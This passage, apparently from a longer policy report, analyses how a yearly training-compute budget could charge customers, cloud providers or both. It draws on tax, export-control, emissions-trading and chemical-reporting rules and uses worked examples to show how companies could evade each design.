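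ICCAT closes this gap by requiring the chartering country to be a member of the commission and the chartering company to be legally established in that country. A compute law could similarly forbid providers from accepting large training orders from anyone without a budget. This rule would be simple, but it would cut off all foreign customers, including those with no plan to evade anything.

A milder clause would put a fallback charge on the provider only when it cannot name a customer whose budget has room for the training. If P took all of a foreign C's work, its total would be 15 × 10^26, so it could accept only 3 × 10^26 of that work unless it trained less itself. Foreign orders would then use up budget that P could spend on its own models, which would give P a strong reason to check who its customers are.

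British tax relief works in a similar way. The customer normally claims for contracted research, but the contractor can claim instead if the customer is outside the system. The accountancy firm BDO lists charities, universities, public bodies and foreign companies among these customers (*R&D Expenditure Credit (RDEC) and merged scheme*).

### Training that nobody ordered

Suppose P trains a model with 8 × 10^26 FLOP without a customer in mind, and C buys it afterwards. If the law charges only the customer that ordered the training, those 8 × 10^26 FLOP count against nobody's budget. The law therefore needs a default clause that counts training without a customer against whoever ran it. That would bring P's total to 15 × 10^26 FLOP.

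Deciding when an order exists is harder. C might have told P that it would probably buy such a model, or promised to buy it only if it passed certain tests. The rules for the US research tax credit give a detailed answer, because they have to distinguish companies that pay for research from companies that buy the results.

Under the IRS's *Qualified research expenses*, a company can count research that it pays someone else to do if it meets three conditions:

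- The agreement comes before the research.
- The research is on the company's behalf, meaning that it has a right to the results, though not necessarily an exclusive one.
- The company must pay even if the research fails.

If payment depends on success, the tax rules treat the company as having bought a product. A companion regulation, listed in the online federal code (eCFR) as *Qualified research for taxable years beginning before January 1, 1986*, covers the contractor's side. Tax authorities still use it despite the date in its heading. Indiana, for instance, cites it when deciding whether a contractor can claim, based on whether payment depended on success and whether the contractor kept "substantial rights" in the results.

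An auditor could answer both questions largely from the contract, which is an advantage over tests of who directed the run. The table shows how the 8 × 10^26 FLOP of commissioned training would be charged if a compute budget copied the US rules.

| Terms of the contract | Who can count the research under the US rules | Resulting charges (× 10^26 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| C pays whatever happens; P keeps no rights | C | P 7, C 12 |
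| C pays only on success; P keeps substantial rights | P | P 15, C 4 |
| C pays only on success; P keeps no rights | Nobody | P 7, C 4 |
| C pays whatever happens; both have rights | C, plus P for spending beyond C's payment | The 8 is divided |

The third row is a serious gap. Tax Notes illustrates it with an engineering company that designs an experimental aircraft engine. The aircraft manufacturer pays only if the design works, and then receives all the rights. Neither gets the credit, because the manufacturer has bought a product and the engineering company has kept no rights. This is harmless for a tax credit, because the government gives away less money, but in a compute budget it would leave 8 × 10^26 FLOP of training charged to neither party.

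Partial success fees would leave less of the training uncharged, because the IRS excludes only the part of a payment that depends on success. If C owed P $600 million in any case and another $300 million if the model worked, with all rights going to C, a third of the training, or about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, would count against nobody's budget.

These gaps reflect companies' different incentives under tax credits and compute budgets. A company seeking a tax credit tries to show that the research was its own, and HMRC expects to investigate cases where both sides have claimed for the same work. Under a compute budget, each side would prefer the research to belong to the other, so the regulator would be looking for work that neither had reported. A budget that uses a tax definition therefore also needs the earlier default clause, so that P is charged whenever the definition assigns the research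 to neither side.

The financial-risk test would also let P and C move charges between them. Suppose C changes the terms for 3 × 10^26 FLOP of its order, so that it pays for that part only if the training succeeds and P keeps some rights. P is now charged for 10 × 10^26 FLOP and C for 9 × 10^26. Both are within the limit, and P has in effect transferred its spare budget to C. A regulator that didn't want companies to trade allowances would have to treat any prior commitment to buy as an order, even a conditional one. C would then be charged for its whole order of 8 × 10^26 FLOP, and only training that no buyer had committed to in advance would count against P.

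Under the tax rules, fees for using someone else's computers can also count as the renter's own research spending, which fits the case where C simply rents computers from P. But the IRS excludes renters that are the computer's main user. A compute budget shouldn't copy that exclusion, because a large training run can occupy a whole cluster for months. When a company pays for research in advance, the expense belongs to the year in which the research takes place. This supports dividing a run that crosses the new year by when the machines performed the operations, not by when C paid.

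### Orders placed through a friendly client

A provider could also use the customer rule to enlarge its own budget. Suppose P wants to train another model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP but has only 3 × 10^26 left. P asks F, a friendly client with an unused budget, to order the model. P trains it, and F licenses it to P. F is charged for the 5 × 10^26 FLOP and P's total stays at 7 × 10^26, although P can now use models that took 12 × 10^26 FLOP to train.

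The US tax rules partly cover this case. A company can't count contracted research if it intends to pass the results to someone else for licence fees or royalties and doesn't use them in its own business. If a compute budget had the same clause, F would not qualify as the customer, and the 5 would be charged to P by default. But F might avoid the clause by finding some minor use for the model in its own business.

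The tax rules for contractors would make matters worse, because a contractor that has to pay to use the results doesn't count as holding substantial rights in them (eCFR). P could therefore pay F a small licence fee and appear to have no stake in the model. A compute budget would need a broader clause, covering any right for P to use the model, free or paid, that P and F agreed before the training ended or within, say, a year afterwards.

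Under the contractor's rules, officials must consider all the agreements between the two companies, not only the research contract. This requirement is worth copying because the licence might be in a separate document, and P could repay F through a discount on ordinary cloud services without any mention of the model.

The broader clause could also apply to honest deals. C might commission a model for its own business and let P offer it to other cloud customers, which would give P a right to use the model without making the order a sham. To allow for this, the regulator could move the charge to P only if F makes little use of the model itself, or if P's payments and discounts cover most of what F paid for the training. HMRC looks at similar evidence, including who takes the financial risk, who will exploit the results, and whether the research grew out of the customer's own strategy. It gives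 weight to a declaration in the contract only if the declaration reflects economic reality. Under the same approach, F's signature on the order would not be enough to show that F was the real customer.

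## Charging the provider whose machines do the training

A provider rule charges training to the company that runs the machines, whoever ordered the work. In the running example, the rule would charge provider P for its own 7 × 10^26 FLOP and for the 8 × 10^26 that customer C trained on P's machines. That puts P at 15 × 10^26, 5 × 10^26 over the limit, while C stays at 4 × 10^26. The charges add up to 19 × 10^26, so the rule counts every operation once.

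P has two simple ways to get back to 10 × 10^26. It can accept only 3 × 10^26 of C's order, or accept the whole order and cut its own training from 7 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^26. C still has 6 × 10^26 of its budget left, but it can use that only if it gets more chips of its own.

No known proposal for training budgets adopts this rule. The closest legal parallels are the EU's carbon market, which charges whoever runs the factory, and a US export rule of November 2026, which holds chip suppliers responsible for whom a data centre serves.

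### Fewer accounts to audit

The case for charging P is mostly practical. Far fewer companies run large AI data centres than rent from them, so a regulator would have fewer accounts to audit. A data centre is also harder to create than a company. If customers were charged, C could get a second budget by registering a new firm. That would not work if providers were charged, unless the new firm also had chips, a building and a power supply.

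The equipment is fairly traceable. Epoch AI has linked most of the world's frontier AI chips to their owners, and Nvidia is preparing to check where some of its chips are. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) describes the plan, which concerns "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Nvidia has given no start date. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, estimates that the location checks would be accurate to about 20 miles at best. That might show that a shipment had reached the right city, but not whose building it was in.

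Some chips go untracked. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China despite US export controls.

Providers also already measure their customers' use, because they bill for it. But a bill doesn't separate training from other work. Someone has to report how much of the use was training, and a provider rule gives both companies a reason to understate it. Suppose C falsely declares that 5 × 10^26 of its 8 × 10^26 operations were used to answer users' questions. P's total falls from 15 × 10^26 to 10 × 10^26, but P still collects its full rent and C still gets its model.

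Under a customer rule, P's own budget doesn't depend on what C was doing, so P's records are a more independent check. Those records are what make the provider rule attractive, but charging P makes them weaker evidence. A regulator could presume that rented time on a large cluster is training unless P shows otherwise, but P would then need to inspect its customers' work more closely than many of them would like.

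Charging the provider depends less on legal definitions than charging the customer does. It doesn't matter whether the customer ordered a model before the provider trained it, or whether the customer pays only if the model works. Training a model that nobody ordered counts against the provider's budget without any special clause. So does training for customers from countries without training budgets, because the provider's machines do the same work for them.

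### Renting from several providers

The rule's main gap is that it doesn't limit how much a developer can train. Suppose C rents 3 × 10^26 from P and 5 × 10^26 from Q, a cloud company that trains no models of its own. This brings P to 10 × 10^26 and Q to 5 × 10^26, while C stays at 4 × 10^26. All three stay within their budgets, but C trains with 12 × 10^26 without hiding anything or setting up false companies.

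In general, C can use its whole budget on its own chips and then add whatever room its providers have left. If B is the yearly budget and s(j) is the unused budget of provider j:

C's training ≤ B + s(1) + s(2) + ... + s(m)

If C used five providers that train nothing themselves, it could reach 60 × 10^26 FLOP, six times the limit that is meant to apply to every organisation. Moving data between providers would be inconvenient, but C could train a different model at each. Rahman's work on distributed training suggests that C might even spread a single large run across several sites.

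The customer rule and the provider rule fail in nearly opposite ways. The table compares both rules on the same arrangements. In the third row, F is the friendly client that orders a model for P's use. The row leaves out C's order.

| Arrangement | Customer rule (× 10^26 FLOP) | Provider rule (× 10^26 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| C rents 8 from P | P 7, C 12: over | P 15, C 4: over |
| C rents 4 from P, and its new company D rents the other 4 | P 7, C 8, D 4: within | P 15, C 4, D 0: over |
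| P trains 5 more for itself, on F's order | P 7, F 5: within | P 12, F 0: over |
| C rents 3 from P and 5 from Q | P 7, C 12, Q 0: over | P 10, C 4, Q 5: within |

The gap defeats a budget meant to hold back the leading developer, since the richest developer can rent from every provider. The rule looks better as a limit on the whole industry. Total training can't exceed B times the number of organisations that run machines, and that number should grow more slowly than the number of developers. But existing providers would have a reason to increase it by splitting into several organisations.

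A developer could also rent from a provider in a country without training budgets. The customer rule has a similar problem with foreign customers, but this one may be worse because the regulator can't inspect the machines. The regulator could forbid C from training abroad, but that would limit the customer, and someone would have to keep track of C.

### Which company runs the machines

P could try to get a second budget by moving half its data centres into a new company. A clause that makes affiliates share one budget would deal with this, and US export regulations have used a similar rule for chips. According to CustomsMobile, a website that reprints the regulations, the August 2026 version limited certain approved companies to keeping at most 25% of their AI computing power outside certain countries. The calculation counted the chips of the company and all its parents and subsidiaries.

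A sale is harder to deal with than a subsidiary. Suppose P sells the machines that train its own models to R, an independent investment fund, and rents them back. If the law charges whoever owns the chips, R's total is 7 × 10^26, P's is 8 × 10^26 and C's is 4 × 10^26. All three are within their limits, although the same engineers still train the same models in the same building.

The EU Emissions Trading System, which limits greenhouse gases from power stations and factories, avoids this by charging whoever runs the plant. Directive 2003/87/EC defines the operator of an installation as the person who operates or controls it. National law may also name a person with decisive economic power over how it functions. Each year, the operator must surrender allowances equal to the installation's emissions in the previous year. If a steelmaker fills a carmaker's order, the steelmaker surrenders the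 allowances. This shouldn't normally change if the steelmaker sells its plant to a fund and leases it back, because it still runs the plant. By the same reasoning, P's sale to R would leave the 7 × 10^26 on P's account.

An operator test gives a less certain result when C rents an entire data centre. If P's staff maintain the machines and control access to them, P looks like the operator. If C takes over the building, brings its own technicians and decides when the machines run, the operator is probably C. A lease could fall anywhere between these, and P and C might adjust it to put the charge on whichever has room in its compute budget. The law would need to list the tasks that make a company the operator, ideally ones that are expensive to hand over just to shift the charge.

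The carbon market is also more flexible than a fixed yearly limit. The EU caps total emissions rather than each plant's, so a steelworks with a full order book can buy more allowances and perhaps recover the cost from its customers. A cloud company that has used up its fixed budget has to turn customers away.

### Cloud companies as hosts and as developers

A budget of 10 × 10^26 FLOP may suit a developer, but it makes little sense for a large cloud company. Suppose Q hosts ten developers that each want to train with 8 × 10^26 FLOP. Q would need a budget of 80 × 10^26. With only 10 × 10^26, it could serve one developer in full and a quarter of another's demand. If a provider ran 500,000 H100 chips all year at 40% of their top 16-bit speed, its customers could train on only about a sixth of them under that budget.

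A regulator could give Q a larger budget, but it would have to choose a basis for setting it. If the budget grows with the number of chips, Q can raise its own limit by buying more. Lifland and colleagues' proposal to limit shares of a company's compute has the same weakness. If the budget grows with the number of customers, Q has a reason to find or invent small ones. Basing it on past use would favour established cloud companies over new ones.

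Any large budget for Q also widens the main gap. If Q may host 80 × 10^26 FLOP and nothing limits C, C can rent all of it without having to deal with several providers.

Unlike Q, P also develops models, so every operation it sells to C is one it can't use itself. P might still prefer C's money, but if the two compete, refusing C both saves P's budget and slows a rival. P wouldn't have to refuse openly, because it could raise its price or offer C machines only in December, once it knows how much budget it has left. A start-up that owns no chips would suffer most, because it would have its full budget of 10 × 10^26 operations but no machines on which to use it.

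One reply is to give P separate budgets, say 10 × 10^26 for its own models and 20 × 10^26 for clients' work. P's own training, at 7 × 10^26, and C's, at 8 × 10^26, would then both fit, and turning C away would no longer free any budget for P's own models. This would remove much of P's reason to favour itself, though P could still refuse a rival for ordinary commercial reasons.

But separate budgets require the regulator to decide whose work each run is, and one advantage of the provider rule was that it avoided that question. P now has 3 × 10^26 left for its own models and 12 × 10^26 left for clients. If it wants to train another model of its own with 5 × 10^26, it can place the order through F again. P's own total stays at 7 × 10^26 and its client total rises to 13 × 10^26. Under the customer rule, such an order used up F's budget. With separate provider budgets, F doesn't need a budget,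 so P could place the order through almost any company.

P can also relabel in the other direction. Once client training has used up its budget of 20 × 10^26, P can train a model as its own and license it to a client. If P can relabel freely in both directions, the two budgets work as a single budget of 30 × 10^26.

The broader clause needed under the customer rule would help, since it applies whenever P has any right to use a model that a client supposedly ordered. A regulator could instead keep a single budget and make P reserve part of it for outsiders on equal terms. That would reduce favouritism, but P could still count F as an outsider. Neither change would stop C from drawing on the budgets of several providers. Preventing that would require a limit on C itself.

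### The US export rule of November 2026

US export law now places a duty on computing suppliers that depends on who their customers are. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best Nvidia chips could still rent them in other countries, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. In 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, concluded that cloud computing fell outside its rules, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, narrows that exemption.

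Under the new section, 15 C.F.R. § 744.24, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides a significant amount of computing to or for certain companies. These have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), added up within one data centre or across "linked" ones.

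The customer's nationality triggers the licence requirement, but the supplier must get the licence. At first, that is whoever exports or transfers the chips. If a data centre starts serving such customers later, its owner, its operator or whoever else makes the transfer must get the licence. Data centres that already served them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or face future export restrictions. The agency will decide applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops.

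Suppose C's parent company is in China and P's data centre is in Malaysia. The licence duty would fall on P or its chip supplier, not on C. The words "to or for" probably cover commissioned training as well as rental, since P's engineers would be using the chips for C. The agency also refers to "direct or indirect access", which suggests adding a middleman wouldn't remove the duty.

TPP measures how fast chips can work. It multiplies a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the number format. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit format, which gives:

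- One H100: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP.
- The threshold in chips: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.
- A year's work at top speed: about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP.
- A year's work at 40% of top speed: about 0.95 × 10^25 FLOP.

That last figure is about 1% of a yearly budget in the running example. To train with 8 × 10^26 FLOP in a year at 40% of top speed, C would need about 64,000 H100s, more than 80 times the threshold.

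The export rule limits a customer's computing capacity, regardless of how long the customer uses it. A customer with 700 H100s stays below the threshold even if it trains on them all year at 40% of top speed, performing 8.7 × 10^24 operations. A customer with 10,000 H100s is far above the threshold, but in a single day it would perform only about 3.4 × 10^23 operations, roughly 1/25 as many. This is reasonable for a government that wants to keep large clusters away from certain companies. Officials also don't have to separate training from other uses, since the rule covers running models too. A yearly budget can't work this way because it has to count what the machines actually did.

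The clause on linked data centres only partly covers customers who divide their work among several data centres. Morrison Foerster describe linked data centres as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. P's and Q's data centres might count as linked if C trained one model across both at the same time, but probably not if it trained a separate model at each. An operator with three unlinked sites could therefore supply such customers with almost 2,300 H100s, three times the threshold, without a licence. Morrison Foerster advise companies with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing that serves these customers from the rest.

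It is also unclear whether different customers' access should be added together. The agency's preamble refers to access for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster write of "companies". If a data centre gives two unrelated Chinese firms 500 H100s each, it passes the threshold only if the two amounts are combined. A provider budget avoids this ambiguity by counting all training on the provider's machines.

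First reactions suggest that suppliers may be stricter than the law. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relays a CNBC report that sellers of Nvidia chips are refusing to supply neoclouds that will rent any of the capacity to Chinese companies. Nvidia's own earlier limit was half of a customer's chips, and the legal threshold allows several hundred H100s. The report relies on two unnamed people and covers only the first week, so it isn't strong evidence. But refusing all such business is easier than checking every customer's ownership and use. Providers under a training budget might likewise refuse customers whose work is hard to classify, including some that only want to run finished models.

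Under the export rule, a supplier's duty depends on what it knows. A provider budget would presumably be stricter, with the 8 × 10^26 FLOP counting against P whether or not P knew that C was training.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

An earlier US rule dealt more directly with cloud companies that help others train models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required a licence, with exceptions, to export advanced chips or the weights of the most advanced models to any country.

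The text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), included a warning for companies that rent out computing power. Such a company might help train a controlled model for a client whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, were outside a list of favoured countries. If the client then moved the weights abroad without a licence, the cloud company could be guilty of aiding and abetting the violation. The cloud company was supposed to ask whether the client intended to export the model and, if so, to apply for a licence or tell the client to apply.

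That made P a possible accomplice to something C did after training, so P's responsibility depended on whether C broke the law. Under a charging rule, by contrast, C's training counts against P's budget even if it is lawful, and no matter how many questions P has asked.

Under one exception, the AI Diffusion Rule also required chip buyers to certify that they wouldn't, without permission, rent out the chips to train controlled models for clients from outside the favoured countries. A January 2026 rule on certain chip exports to China contains a comparable condition. Whoever receives the chips must screen customers and prevent unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026).

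Conditions like these could help apply a training budget to foreign providers. Chip makers could sell large quantities only to companies that agree to report their training compute and stay within a budget, wherever their data centres are. A provider that broke the agreement might get no more chips, although it would keep the ones it had. Export conditions also don't cover chips that never leave the country. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, so a training budget would need a domestic rule as well.

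The government never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. It announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and formally did so in the rule of 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster notes that the rescission removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule's provisions, including the export category for model weights that the warning to cloud companies relied on.

One of the abandoned provisions was a little like a yearly budget. In AGORA's copy, an exception allowed exports of up to 26,900,000 TPP of chips, or about 1,700 H100s, to a single recipient per calendar year. But the limit applied only to new deliveries, and chips last for years, so a company's computing power could grow each year within the limit. A company that took its full quota three years running would have about 5,100 H100s. At 40% of top speed, it could train with 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP a year, three times as much as with the first year's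 chips alone.

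## Charging both, dividing the charge, or trading allowances

Customer C can avoid a rule that charges only customers by founding new companies, and a rule that charges only providers by spreading its orders over several clouds. A legislator might try to close both gaps by charging both C and provider P for the same training.

### Charging both companies in full

Under a double charge, the 8 × 10^26 FLOP that C trains on P's machines count against both budgets. P reaches 15 × 10^26 and C reaches 12 × 10^26, so both exceed the limit of 10 × 10^26. The charges add up to 27 × 10^26, although the machines performed only 19 × 10^26 FLOP.

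When both the provider and the customer are charged, an arrangement is lawful only if it would pass under both the customer rule and the provider rule. The table repeats the earlier evasions and adds one. D is again C's new company, F is the friendly client, and Q is the cloud company without models of its own. The third row leaves out C's order.

| Arrangement | Double charge (× 10^26 FLOP) | Over the limit |
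|---|---|---|
| C rents 8 from P | P 15, C 12 | P and C |
| C rents 4 from P, and D rents the other 4 | P 15, C 8, D 4 | P |
| P trains 5 more for itself, on F's order | P 12, F 5 | P |
| C rents 3 from P and 5 from Q | P 10, C 12, Q 5 | C |
| C rents 4 from Q, and D rents another 4 from Q | P 7, C 8, D 4, Q 8 | Nobody |

Neither trick works alone, but the last row shows that C can still get its 12 × 10^26 by using both a new company and a different cloud. Doing both takes more effort than doing either one, though probably not much for a developer of this size.

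Ready-made models are another gap. If Q trains a model that C buys afterwards, only Q is charged. The same training counts against one budget or two depending on when C signed, so the definition of an order matters even more than under the customer rule.

The main cost falls on honest renting. Write p for P's own training, c for C's training on its own chips, x for the contracted training and B for the yearly budget:

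- P's limit: p + x ≤ B
- C's limit: c + x ≤ B
- Together: p + c + 2x ≤ 2B

Each rented operation uses two operations' worth of budget. With p at 7 and c at 4, C can rent only 3 × 10^26 operations from P, for a total of 7 × 10^26, whereas it could train with 10 × 10^26 on its own chips. A start-up without chips is even worse off, because it shares its provider's budget with every other customer.

So developers would have a strong reason to buy chips, or to sign leases that make them count as the operator. That would probably make the budget harder to police, because the regulator can compare a developer's own count with a cloud company's billing records, but a developer with a private cluster keeps both sets of records itself. If C does rent, both companies gain from mislabelling training, as they do under the provider rule.

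Most of this damage comes from counting both charges against the same budget. A law could instead set one limit on the training a company orders, wherever it happens, and a separate limit on the training that happens on its machines, whoever ordered it. Training a company runs for itself on its own machines would count towards both.

| Company | Training ordered (× 10^26 FLOP) | Training hosted (× 10^26 FLOP) |
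|---|---|---|
| P | 7 | 15 |
| C | 12 | 4 |
| Total | 19 | 19 |

Each column now adds up to the real total, and C has no reason to prefer owning to renting. If the limits were 10 × 10^26 for ordering and 20 × 10^26 for hosting, C would be 2 × 10^26 over and P would be within both. But C could then move 4 × 10^26 to D again, because P's hosting total of 15 × 10^26 is within the limit. A hosting limit of 10 × 10^26 would stop that, but it would also make large cloud companies turn away most of their customers.

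### Dividing the charge

Splitting the charge also avoids counting the same work twice. If P and C are each charged for half of the 8 × 10^26, P reaches 11 × 10^26 and C reaches 8 × 10^26. The total is correct at 19 × 10^26, but P is over the limit and C is under it.

Environmental accountants have long faced a similar problem. A factory pollutes because a customer wants its goods, so both are partly responsible, but if both report all of the pollution, the national total counts it twice. *A consistent input-output formulation of shared producer and consumer responsibility* (Gallego and Lenzen, 2005) divides responsibility along a supply chain into shares that don't overlap and together cover everything. Each company keeps a fraction of the responsibility for its own pollution and for what its suppliers pass on to it, and passes the rest to its buyers.

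Lenzen, Murray and colleagues (2007), in *Shared producer and consumer responsibility*, work through the example of food in a glass jar, measured in hectares of land. (The final column splits responsibility by value added, which comes up below.)

| Stage | Land used on site | Everyone reports all upstream land | Half kept, half passed on | Split by value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sand mine | 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
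| Glass maker | 0.4 | 8.4 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Container maker | 0.2 | 8.6 | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| Food manufacturer | 0.2 | 8.8 | 0.7 | 0.74 |
| Consumer | 0 | 8.8 | 0.7 | 0.42 |
| Sum | 8.8 | 42.6 | 8.8 | 8.8 |

If everyone reports all the land used to make their product, the total is almost five times the 8.8 hectares actually in use. Both methods of sharing bring the total back to 8.8 hectares.

For a training contract, the method reduces to two lines. Write α for the fraction that P passes on to C:

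- P's charge = p + (1 − α)x
- C's charge = c + αx

The charges add up to p + c + x whatever α is. Setting α to 0 gives the provider rule, and setting it to 1 gives the customer rule. In the running example, P stays within its budget only if α is at least 0.625, and C only if α is at most 0.75. At 0.7, P's total is 9.4 × 10^26 and C's is 9.6 × 10^26, so the whole order is lawful. But that range depends on how much P and C trained elsewhere during the year, so it would be different for another pair of companies, and a regulator would have no principled reason to pick it.

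### How companies would work around a fixed share

Splitting the charge in fixed shares lets a developer exceed the budget by renting compute. Suppose D owns no chips and rents 20 × 10^26 FLOP from Q. If each is charged half, both are at exactly the 10 × 10^26 limit, and D has lawfully trained with twice the budget. In general, a developer that rents all its compute can use up to B/α, where B is the budget and α is the customer's share of the charge, if its providers have enough room left in their own budgets. C could do the same by selling its own chips to Q and renting all 12 × 10^26 back. C and Q would then be at 6 × 10^26 each, and P at 7 × 10^26.

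P and C could also rewrite part of their contract as a lease under which C's staff run the machines. If the lease covers a quarter of the order, 2 × 10^26, that part counts entirely as C's own training, and the companies split the other 6 × 10^26. P ends up at 10 × 10^26 and C at 9 × 10^26, both within the limit.

Lenzen and colleagues point out another weakness of fixed shares. If the food manufacturer sells through an agent that merely passes the jar along, the agent bears half of the footprint that reaches it, and the consumer's share falls from 0.7 to 0.35 hectares. They object that this "creates incentives for de-merging". C could likewise rent through a middleman. P would still bear 4 × 10^26, but the middleman and C would bear 2 × 10^26 each, so C's total would drop from 8 × 10^26 to 6 × 10^26.

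Their remedy lets each company keep a fraction equal to its value added divided by its net output. Value added is roughly a company's sales minus its purchases from other companies, and net output excludes sales within the same industry. The container maker adds $4.8 million in value to produce $8 million worth of containers, so it keeps 60%. An agent that adds no value keeps nothing, and inserting one no longer changes anyone else's share.

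That solves the middleman problem, but a training contract would give companies other ways to change the split. Suppose C pays P $800 million and P spends $200 million of it on electricity and other purchases. P's value added is $600 million, or 75%, so it is charged for 6 × 10^26 of the order. That brings P's total to 13 × 10^26 and C's to 6 × 10^26. Then P sells the chips to an investment fund without moving them and leases them back for $400 million a year. P's value added falls to $200 million, or 25%, so it is charged for only 2 × 10^26 of the order. P's total is now 9 × 10^26 and C's is 10 × 10^26, and both companies are within their budgets. The fund is charged nothing, because under this method responsibility passes only from seller to buyer.

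The formula's rationale doesn't carry over well either. Lenzen and colleagues use value added as a stand-in for control, reasoning that a company that transforms its inputs a lot usually has a lot of control over the product. In a plain rental, C writes the code and decides how large the run is, however much P earns from the machines. If chips became scarce and rents doubled, P's value added would rise, but its control over C's training would stay the same. Some organisations that tried the method similarly objected that value added partly reflects scarcity. One suggested using operating surplus instead, but the results would then depend more on how accountants group the companies.

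Researchers still disagree about how to set the shares. In *Distance-based shared responsibility*, Temurshoev and Miller propose basing them on a sector's average distance from other points in the supply chain. Chen, Xu and Gao offer a model without such parameters in *Reconciling Producer and Consumer Responsibilities*.

Under a compute budget, the law would also have to treat C as the final consumer, even though C, unlike someone eating the food, sells access to its models. If C kept 60% of a charge of 10 × 10^26 and passed on the rest, 4 × 10^26 would effectively disappear, because it would go to businesses and individuals who have no training budgets.

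Lenzen and colleagues make one argument for sharing that still holds, which is that it gives suppliers and buyers a reason to cooperate on reducing the damage. If each is charged half, P benefits when C finds a way to train with fewer operations, but C benefits less, because each operation it saves frees only half an operation in its own budget. A poorly chosen share also has much worse consequences in a compute budget, where it can make an order illegal, than in a footprint report, where it makes a company look greener or dirtier than it is.

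### A fallback charge on the provider

A more practical compromise is to charge C and apply the earlier fallback charge to P only for training that P can't assign to a customer with a budget. Unlike a double charge, this doesn't use up any of P's own budget when P serves identified customers.

The wording of the fallback affects whether C can train beyond its budget. C has 6 × 10^26 left after training on its own chips, which covers only part of the order. If the fallback charges P for whatever C's budget can't cover, P is charged the remaining 2 × 10^26. C is then at 10 × 10^26 and P at 9 × 10^26, and both are within the law, even though C has trained with 12 × 10^26 by in effect using some of P's budget. A regulator that wants to limit C should therefore apply the fallback only when no budget-holder has been identified, and require P to stop C's jobs once C's budget runs out.

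Income tax works similarly. An employer deducts tax from wages and sends it to the government, but the tax is the employee's. Under US "backup withholding" rules, a bank or other payer must also hold back part of certain payments if the recipient hasn't supplied a valid taxpayer number. P could likewise deduct operations from C's account while the machines run, and bear the charge itself if C had no account.

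Withholding could also help with the problem of telling training from other work, because C would have to prove how it had used the chips. In the earlier case, 10,000 H100 chips rented for 30 days could perform about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP at top speed, and P would deduct the full amount. If C later showed that it had trained at 40% of top speed, it would get about 1.6 × 10^25 back. If it showed that it had only run a finished model, it would get everything back. The disadvantage is that an honest C might be unable to use much of its budget while the regulator checked its claim.

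Some evidence suggests that the point of collection matters. Kopczuk, Marion and colleagues (2016), in *Does Tax-Collection Invariance Hold?*, studied US states that collect diesel tax at different points in the supply chain. When collection moved upstream from retailers, consumers bore substantially more of the tax and revenue rose, which is consistent with some companies finding it easier to evade tax than others. NBER's *Point of Collection and the Pass-Through of Excise Taxes* (2013) relates the study to whether a carbon tax should fall on energy producers or users.

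The result supports collecting from cloud companies, but their incentives differ from a fuel distributor's. A distributor has no fixed allowance of diesel to save for itself, while P has a training budget that it wants to save for its own models. If P only deducts from C's account, it has little to gain from a false count. Once the fallback applies, P would bear the charge itself, so it might invent a customer or accept a doubtful one with an unused budget. Checks on whether the named customer really ordered the work would still be necessary.

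### Contract manufacturing of chemicals

US chemical reporting rules cover an arrangement close to commissioned training, in which one company makes a chemical to another's order. Manufacturers must periodically tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) what they produce. EPA's *TSCA Chemical Data Reporting Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that both companies count as manufacturers if the first produces the chemical exclusively for the second, and the second specifies the substance and controls the total amount and the basic technology. C would meet much the same test if P trained a model exclusively for C, and C set the design, the size of the run and the training method.

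The Code of Federal Regulations' *Duplicative reporting* requires one report per site and makes both the customer and the producer liable if nobody files it. The customer can start the report and have the producer complete it, or the two can agree in writing that the producer will file the whole report using information from the customer.

EPA says the producer must still file its own part even if a contract assigns the report to the customer. When both file, the customer describes the chemical and its uses, the producer describes the manufacturing, and both give the amount produced. Neither sees the other's submission.

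This would suit compute well, because C and P can each estimate the operations from different records. The regulator could compare the two figures and charge C once for the 8 × 10^26 operations. Both companies would be liable if the run never appeared in the register, but that liability wouldn't use up P's budget. The double charge uses up P's budget even when both companies have reported the run correctly.

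A simpler approach is to make both companies responsible but have only one report. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Co-manufacturers and co-processors* does this for certain notices about past production, letting the companies decide who files and holding each liable if nobody does. This is less useful for training because the regulator would get one count instead of two.

Under the chemical rules, a producer that makes the same chemical for several customers isn't working exclusively for any of them, so it bears the whole reporting duty. That is harmless for reporting, but under a compute budget it would let C add a second customer with a token interest in the model and shift all 8 × 10^26 to P. P could also arrange this for a client that had nearly used up its budget. A compute rule would do better to divide the charge for a jointly ordered run among the customers according to what each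 had commissioned.

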